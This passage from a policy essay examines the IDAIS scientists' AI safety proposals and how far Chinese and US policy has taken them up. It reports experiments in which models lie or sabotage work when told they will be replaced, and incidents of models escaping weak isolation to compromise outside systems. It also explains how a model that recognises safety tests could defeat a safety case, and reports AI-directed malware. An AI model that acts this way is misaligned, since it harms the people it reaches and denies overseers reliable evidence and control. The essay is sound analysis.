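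3. **Safety case.** The company must now show that the model will not copy itself. It estimates that the model will try in 1 of every 10,000 long jobs, that monitoring software will miss 1 attempt in 100, and that network controls will fail to stop 1 in 100 of those. That makes one escape per 100 million jobs. With 10 million jobs a year, the chance of an escape is about 10% a year.
4. **Audit and approval.** Outside auditors examine the company's staff, systems and records. The experts reject a 10% risk, so the company adds another barrier that stops 99 of every 100 remaining attempts. The risk falls to about 0.1% a year, and they approve.
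5. **Release.** The country's rules have passed the international audit, so the company can sell the model abroad. It keeps checking the model's behaviour and reports incidents. The safety case assumed that the model cannot rent computers, so when a customer connects it to a service that can, an automatic check shuts it down.

The procedure could fail at the second step if the tests miss an ability. A model tested with poor tools might complete only 15 tasks and need no safety case, but a customer with better tools might later get it to complete 45. Monitoring after release could catch this only if the model still runs on the company's servers.

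A deceptive model would do more damage, because it could corrupt the evidence for every later step. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that models had learned to distinguish safety tests from real use. If a model behaves well only in tests, the company's estimate of 1 attempt in 10,000 is worthless. Even if the estimate were right, multiplying the failure rates assumes that the three barriers fail independently. A model that tries to escape only when all three are weak could turn one expected escape in a thousand years into ten a year. The Beijing list forbids such deception, but regulators cannot enforce that rule with tests the model can recognise. They would need evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation, such as reliable readings of its inner workings or barriers that hold even if it is hostile.

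The last weakness is that a state might not join. Losing access to foreign markets would hurt a small exporter, but a country with a huge home market might accept the loss, and a model given away for free doesn't need market access. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* suggests that the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, are far from a common system. At one 2026 gathering, the American delegate spoke mainly about adoption, economic growth and liberty. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety.

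Better verification would make joining less risky, since inspectors could check a model without seeing its trained parameters or a company's trade secrets. But the Tsinghua scholar Dong warns in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that it would be naive to expect verification to remove politics from technology. Somebody still has to decide where to set the red lines and whose test data to use.

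### Shanghai: evidence of systems that resist control

Earlier statements had treated loss of control as a future danger, but in July 2025 the Shanghai signatories wrote that some current systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They pointed to case studies and experiments on deception. Scientists typically give a model a goal that conflicts with its instructions, or tell it that they are about to replace it, and watch whether it lies or sabotages the work. Such experiments show that a model can behave this way and sometimes does, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use, because the situations are artificial.

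The signatories asked governments to require that AI systems undergo strict safety evaluations and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour before release, and that they be monitored before and after. According to an account on the Chinese portal NetEase, the signatories also called for third-party assessment, disclosure of risks and a way to switch systems off at any time.

The signatories also called for global, verifiable red lines and an international body to coordinate standards. These red lines concern behaviour, which avoids some of the difficulty in the Beijing dialogue's bans on abilities. It is much easier for an inspector to look for evidence that a system copied itself without approval than to prove that it never could. But inspectors may discover the behaviour only after it has caused harm. The signatories also proposed "safe-by-design" AI, which is close to what Russell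 proposes.

Verifiable red lines soon gained wider support. In September 2025, more than 200 political leaders, Nobel laureates and other experts asked governments to agree on such lines by the end of 2026, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). Their text, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, cites deceptive behaviour by existing systems as one reason to act quickly. Less than a month before that deadline, Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) was still urging Britain to use its G20 presidency to secure guardrails against loss of control, and warning that it would need both the US and China.

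### London: misuse by people

The London statement shifts the focus from AI systems that resist their makers to people who use AI to attack others. It mentions loss of control only near the end, as one of several future risks. In the English and Chinese texts published by Tsinghua University, the signatories argue that AI reduces the skill needed to cause harm and increases the amount of harm possible. They write that by April 2026, frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. Such systems may already have crossed the Beijing list's line on cyberattacks, if the list is read strictly.

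For these models, the signatories want governments and developers to set capability thresholds together. A model that reached a threshold would be tested before release, and its developer would delay wider access if the results warranted it. The signatories want a "legal compact" to back these steps, not only voluntary promises. During the delay, trusted defenders would use the model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers could exploit them. Once the most capable models were available, developers would check users' identities and watch for misuse.

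Biology is on a slower timetable, but the signatories wrote that in two years frontier systems had gone from performing well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them at designing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. They therefore want governments to test whether models help experts or novices misuse biology, and to oversee riskier systems more strictly, as governments do with laboratories that handle dangerous germs. They also want compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other genetic material. Screening works even when an AI safeguard has failed, because someone with a dangerous design still needs the physical material.

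Most of these controls depend on the developer keeping the model, so they are hard to apply to open-weight models. A developer cannot check who is running a downloaded copy, monitor its use, or take it back. A delay before release therefore matters most for these models. Once the files are online, the main protection inside the model is the knowledge the developer left out of it. For biology, the signatories recommend removing the most dangerous knowledge from the training data, though they do not regard this as a lasting solution on its own. They make no such proposal for cyberattacks, where it would be harder because finding flaws to exploit takes much the same knowledge as finding flaws to fix.

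### The one-year forecast

The London signatories predicted that non-state actors "with minimal capacity", including individuals and criminal gangs, would gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, by about April 2027. The official Chinese translation describes these actors as having "extremely limited resources" (资源极为有限), which could also apply to a highly skilled hacker with no money. The signatories did not specify which capabilities would count. The forecast could come true without any attack because it concerns access to a capability.

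Many others have since given similar warnings. In June 2026, officials from the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand said AI was about to make hacking much more powerful, according to Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026). More than 100 signatories of an open letter warned that hospitals and companies could soon be at risk, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). In Shanghai, the chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) described frontier AI as a potential threat to critical infrastructure. These warnings show that many people share the concern of the Dialogues' signatories, but they are also predictions, so they can't confirm the signatories' forecast.

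Actual break-ins are better evidence. In October 2026, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), after several organisations disclosed that their AI models had escaped poorly isolated environments and compromised outsiders' systems. These incidents show that AI can break into real organisations without a person directing each step. But the models belonged to the organisations that disclosed the failures, not to amateurs who had got hold of a powerful tool. The incidents are therefore closer to loss of control, which the London signatories discussed at the end of their statement, than to misuse, which they put first.

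In September 2026, the security group Talos described malware that lets commercial AI models direct its actions. The headline about it appeared beside iTnews' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks* (2026). Such malware is closer to the forecast, since attackers write it. But software that takes instructions from a chatbot is much less serious than an attack that shuts down a power grid, and there seems to be no publicly confirmed case so far of an unskilled group using AI to do anything on that scale.

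The forecast has more than four months left to run, and open-weight models may determine whether it comes true. The Singapore Consensus put these models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. If that gap holds for hacking, the abilities that the signatories saw in frontier systems in April 2026 would become freely downloadable between July 2026 and April 2027. Researchers could test whether this has happened by giving novices the best open-weight model and measuring how much of a professional attack they can complete on an isolated network.

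## How far the advocacy reaches Chinese policy

The IDAIS rules have no force until a government adopts them. Yao and several Tsinghua colleagues can put their case to senior officials, and China's leaders now talk publicly about losing control of AI. But Chinese law does not include the strictest rules that Yao and Zhang have signed, and it is hard to tell whether the scientists changed what leaders say.

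### Access to leaders

The IDAIS scientists met Chinese officials after the Beijing dialogue in March 2024. That June, Xi wrote Yao a public letter, which *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes as praise for his scientific work. The letter is good evidence that the leadership values Yao, but it doesn't endorse his warnings. A month later, he gave one of his bluntest warnings at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Premier Li Qiang also spoke. Yao said that people had found a way to create a species many times more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

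The most senior meeting on record came in July 2025, just before the next conference. Yao joined the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie of Microsoft to meet Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party Secretary, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*. Chen is one of the 24 members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, and a former president of Tsinghua. He told his guests that Shanghai was pursuing innovation and safety governance together, and they replied that progress had to be balanced with safety. The meeting shows that Yao can reach a top leader, but the official account does not name the risks they discussed or record what Yao himself told Chen.

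Zhang's known access is less direct. He speaks at government-hosted events such as the China Development Forum, but Singer and colleagues do not include him among the four people they single out as builders of China's AI safety body.

### CnAISDA

That body is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition that China presents as its counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. Britain and the United States announced theirs at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and several Chinese groups then competed to become the national equivalent. In July 2024 the Party leadership called for an AI safety supervision system, without specifying which risks it should cover. CnAISDA appeared in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. Xue Lan's Institute for AI International Governance and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the event.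 CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

The officially backed text closest to the IDAIS statements is a paper that CnAISDA shared in Paris, five months after the Venice dialogue. The English version proposes "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls only for early warning about such systems (进行预警). Without thresholds, it doesn't specify when a regulator should act or commit anyone to acting. Both versions call for scientific consensus on red lines, more investment in safety research, and the means to stop dangerous models from spreading, but neither gives a figure for the investment. CnAISDA's name differs in a similar way, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

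In June 2025, Singer and colleagues could find no dedicated staff, research team or budget at CnAISDA. Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. Some CnAISDA members test models, but the association itself mainly represents China abroad. Singer and colleagues think the government backs it largely to gain a place in international discussions.

Huo Fupeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, made the relationship a little clearer that July when he said that institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". CnAISDA also released an updated set of voluntary safety commitments, and five more companies joined the original 17, Concordia AI reported. The signatories promise to maintain safety teams and test their models. But the new text refers to risks in "frontier fields" without defining them, and it drops an earlier mention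 of agents and AI with a physical body, the two technologies that worry Zhang most.

### Xue Lan's two roles

Xue has the longest record of working in both government policy and advocacy on AI risk. He advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and co-wrote the Science paper with Yao and Zhang. In 2021 he chaired a government advisory committee that published ethical norms for AI, including a call to keep AI under human control at all times.

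On 30 April 2026 Xue spoke on a panel with Tegmark at a Capitol Hill meeting on existential risk convened by Senator Bernie Sanders. According to the transcript in I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), he called international efforts fragmented and less effective than they should be. He blamed rivalry between states, the speed of the technology and uncertainty about the risks. He wanted the United States and China to work together on safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols.

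Sanders also asked what China was doing about the risks. Xue said the government regulates quickly, accepts some gaps and fixes them later. He said it should avoid heavy punishment where a nudge may work, except where there is a clear danger to the public. That exception could allow the IDAIS rules on dangerous systems, but the general approach is much gentler than that of IDAIS.

Xue spoke more plainly about loss of control to the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, that July. In the newsletter Pekingnology's translation, he called it the most concerning of three kinds of risk and said it had already begun to emerge. He wanted to prevent AI from improving itself without human engineers. He brought up the industry's growing talk of a pause, but when the interviewer asked whether one could work, he returned to the danger of self-improvement. He also praised Xi's foresight and said no other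 country was as proactive as China. Because Xue explains government policy as well as trying to shape it, his public remarks are weak evidence of what he advises in private.

### What officials have adopted

Li Qiang told the July 2025 conference that people should always control AI. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, his three suggestions were wider access to AI, innovation and governance, in that order. The conference also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, with proposals for risk assessments, shared testing platforms, emergency response and more safety research. Concordia AI doubted its practical effect because the plan does not name a government body to carry it out.

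Xi went further in his July 2026 speech *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, calling on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The China specialist Rebecca Arcesati notes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was his first known use of "loss of control" (失控) about AI specifically. In January he had used it about future technologies in general.

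The table sorts the scientists' main demands by how far each had progressed by July 2026, and lists what China and the United States have agreed since then.

| Demand | Closest official text | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AI under human control | Speeches by Li and Xi | In words |
| Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Xi's speech | In words, and in general terms in law |
| Safety tests before release | 2023 measures on generative AI | Partly in rules |
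| Incident reports between governments | US-China agreement, September 2026 | In words |
| A responsible party for every agent (Zhang) | Chair's statement, July 2026: clear authority, limits and tracing | Partly in words |
| A third or a tenth of budgets for safety | Action Plan: more research, no figure | Not adopted |
| Registration by capability or computing power | 2023 measures: filing by public influence | Not adopted |
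| A safety case above a warning threshold | None | Not adopted |
| Shutdown of any system that crosses a red line | None | Not adopted |

China does have compulsory tests and a register, but they serve a different purpose. According to Singer and colleagues, the 2023 measures require providers to assess their services mainly to prevent politically sensitive output. Article 17 also requires a provider to file its algorithms with the regulator if the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people. The provider of a weak public chatbot may therefore have to file, while a laboratory that uses a far stronger model only internally does not. IDAIS would require registration of the stronger model but not the chatbot.

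Regulators can also suspend a service that breaks the measures. That penalizes misconduct, whereas the IDAIS shutdown rule would apply because of a model's capabilities. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring of AI risks but sets no capability limits for developers.

Even when leaders repeat the scientists' demands, they may mean something different by them. Arcesati points out that "controllable" AI in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She sees no clear sign that leaders worry about alignment as safety researchers understand it. Xi's reference to "inherent" risks (内生) is one hint that they might, since the term could mean flaws in the models themselves. The chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference is more concrete. It asks leading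 AI companies to develop models "with prudence" and equip them with guardrails. But its points on security risks use the word "must" only for agents, and they set no penalty for noncompliance.

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects binding rules to follow. In the DigiChina forum, she predicts more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies can publish. Such rules would bring China much closer to the Venice procedure.

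### Talks with the United States

The clearest movement since then has been between governments. The US and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year Xi and President Biden affirmed that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes as the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached. The talks then lapsed for two years. In September 2026 the two sides discussed AI alongside trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, they agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

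Tsinghua scholars may have helped to prepare this channel, which resembles the Venice proposal for national authorities to share incident reports. In July 2025, two Tsinghua centres, including the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), co-hosted a private workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. CISS has published an article arguing that unofficial talks of this kind build expert agreement that can eventually support official talks. There is no public evidence that this workshop did so.

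Much of the channel's content is still undecided. Before the November round, the state-media commentary account 玉渊谭天 wrote that the governments had yet to define serious loss of control or settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what would happen if one side stayed silent. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides would also share testing methods in the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

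Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that when the presidents met in Shenzhen that month, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi repeated that AI must stay under human control. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. IDAIS wants a safety case at that stage, so even a fully working incident channel could leave out the main part of the scientists' procedure.

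### Whether the scientists changed minds

Chinese officials were using similar language before IDAIS existed. In July 2023, three months before the first dialogue, ambassador Zhang Jun told the UN Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button. MIRI, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, includes his remarks in its collection of quotations, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The Foreign Ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative is dated 20 October 2023, eleven days before the Ditchley Park statement came out.

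Leaders also listen to other experts. In April 2025, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University briefed a Politburo study session on AI. The session's official summary called for "systems for technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response", and Xi used almost the same words in July 2026. Three months after the session, Zheng warned in public that AI in charge of its own training could escape human control. Singer and colleagues take the Politburo summary as a sign that the CnAISDA group may be influencing the leadership. The summary could equally reflect the influence of Zheng, or of officials who had been worried for years.

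A better test is to look for ideas distinctive to IDAIS, such as capability thresholds and safety cases. Thresholds appear in CnAISDA's English paper, but neither idea appears in Xi's speech or the chair's statement. The chair's statement uses the word "thresholds" once, but to mean barriers to international cooperation on AI that should be lowered. The public evidence therefore traces IDAIS's ideas to CnAISDA but little further, although private advice would leave no public record.

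China's own progress may explain more of the change. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues in the DigiChina forum that leaders treated the safety of foundation models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged. Now that the models are near the frontier, the risks could arise in China, and a country that wants to lead on AI has to address them. The scientists still mattered in the way experts often do, by having arguments and foreign contacts ready when the government wanted them.

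### Three objections

Dong Ting of Tsinghua points out that agreed warnings have not slowed competition. Xi's July speech supports this view, since he urged countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" in AI before he turned to its dangers. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, replies that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. That is a reasonable answer for an incident channel, which rivals can use without slowing down, but not for the IDAIS rules that would delay or stop a model, because a country that obeys them when others don't may fall behind.

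In September 2026 the American writer Noah Smith argued that Chinese leaders and companies are not yet worried enough. The companies' commitments fit his argument. They are voluntary, and Concordia AI found that what firms publish about carrying them out is too generic to judge. Lu and Schaefer see more change among leaders than Smith does, but Lu also wrote in July 2026 that China imposed only "modest requirements" on foundation models. Strict rules on capabilities would be the best evidence against Smith's argument.

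The last objection is that Yao and Zhang may only want to help Chinese companies. Yao's students and Zhang's institute help build China's AI industry, and both men would lose standing if the state turned against it. But the rules they have endorsed would burden Chinese developers as well as American ones, which makes that motive less likely. Their advocacy has so far had little effect on Chinese companies because the government has not adopted those rules.

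Open-weight models would be a harder test of the scientists' independence, since China's developers lead in releasing them and the IDAIS controls work badly once a model is public. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now heads CISS, has defended open models against Bengio's warnings. She accepts that they may be easier to misuse but argues that openness makes their faults easier to find. Xi also encouraged open source in his July speech. Some media reports suggest that Beijing might restrict the release of its strongest models. Arcesati cautions that if it does, the reason could be fear of leaking technology to rivals.
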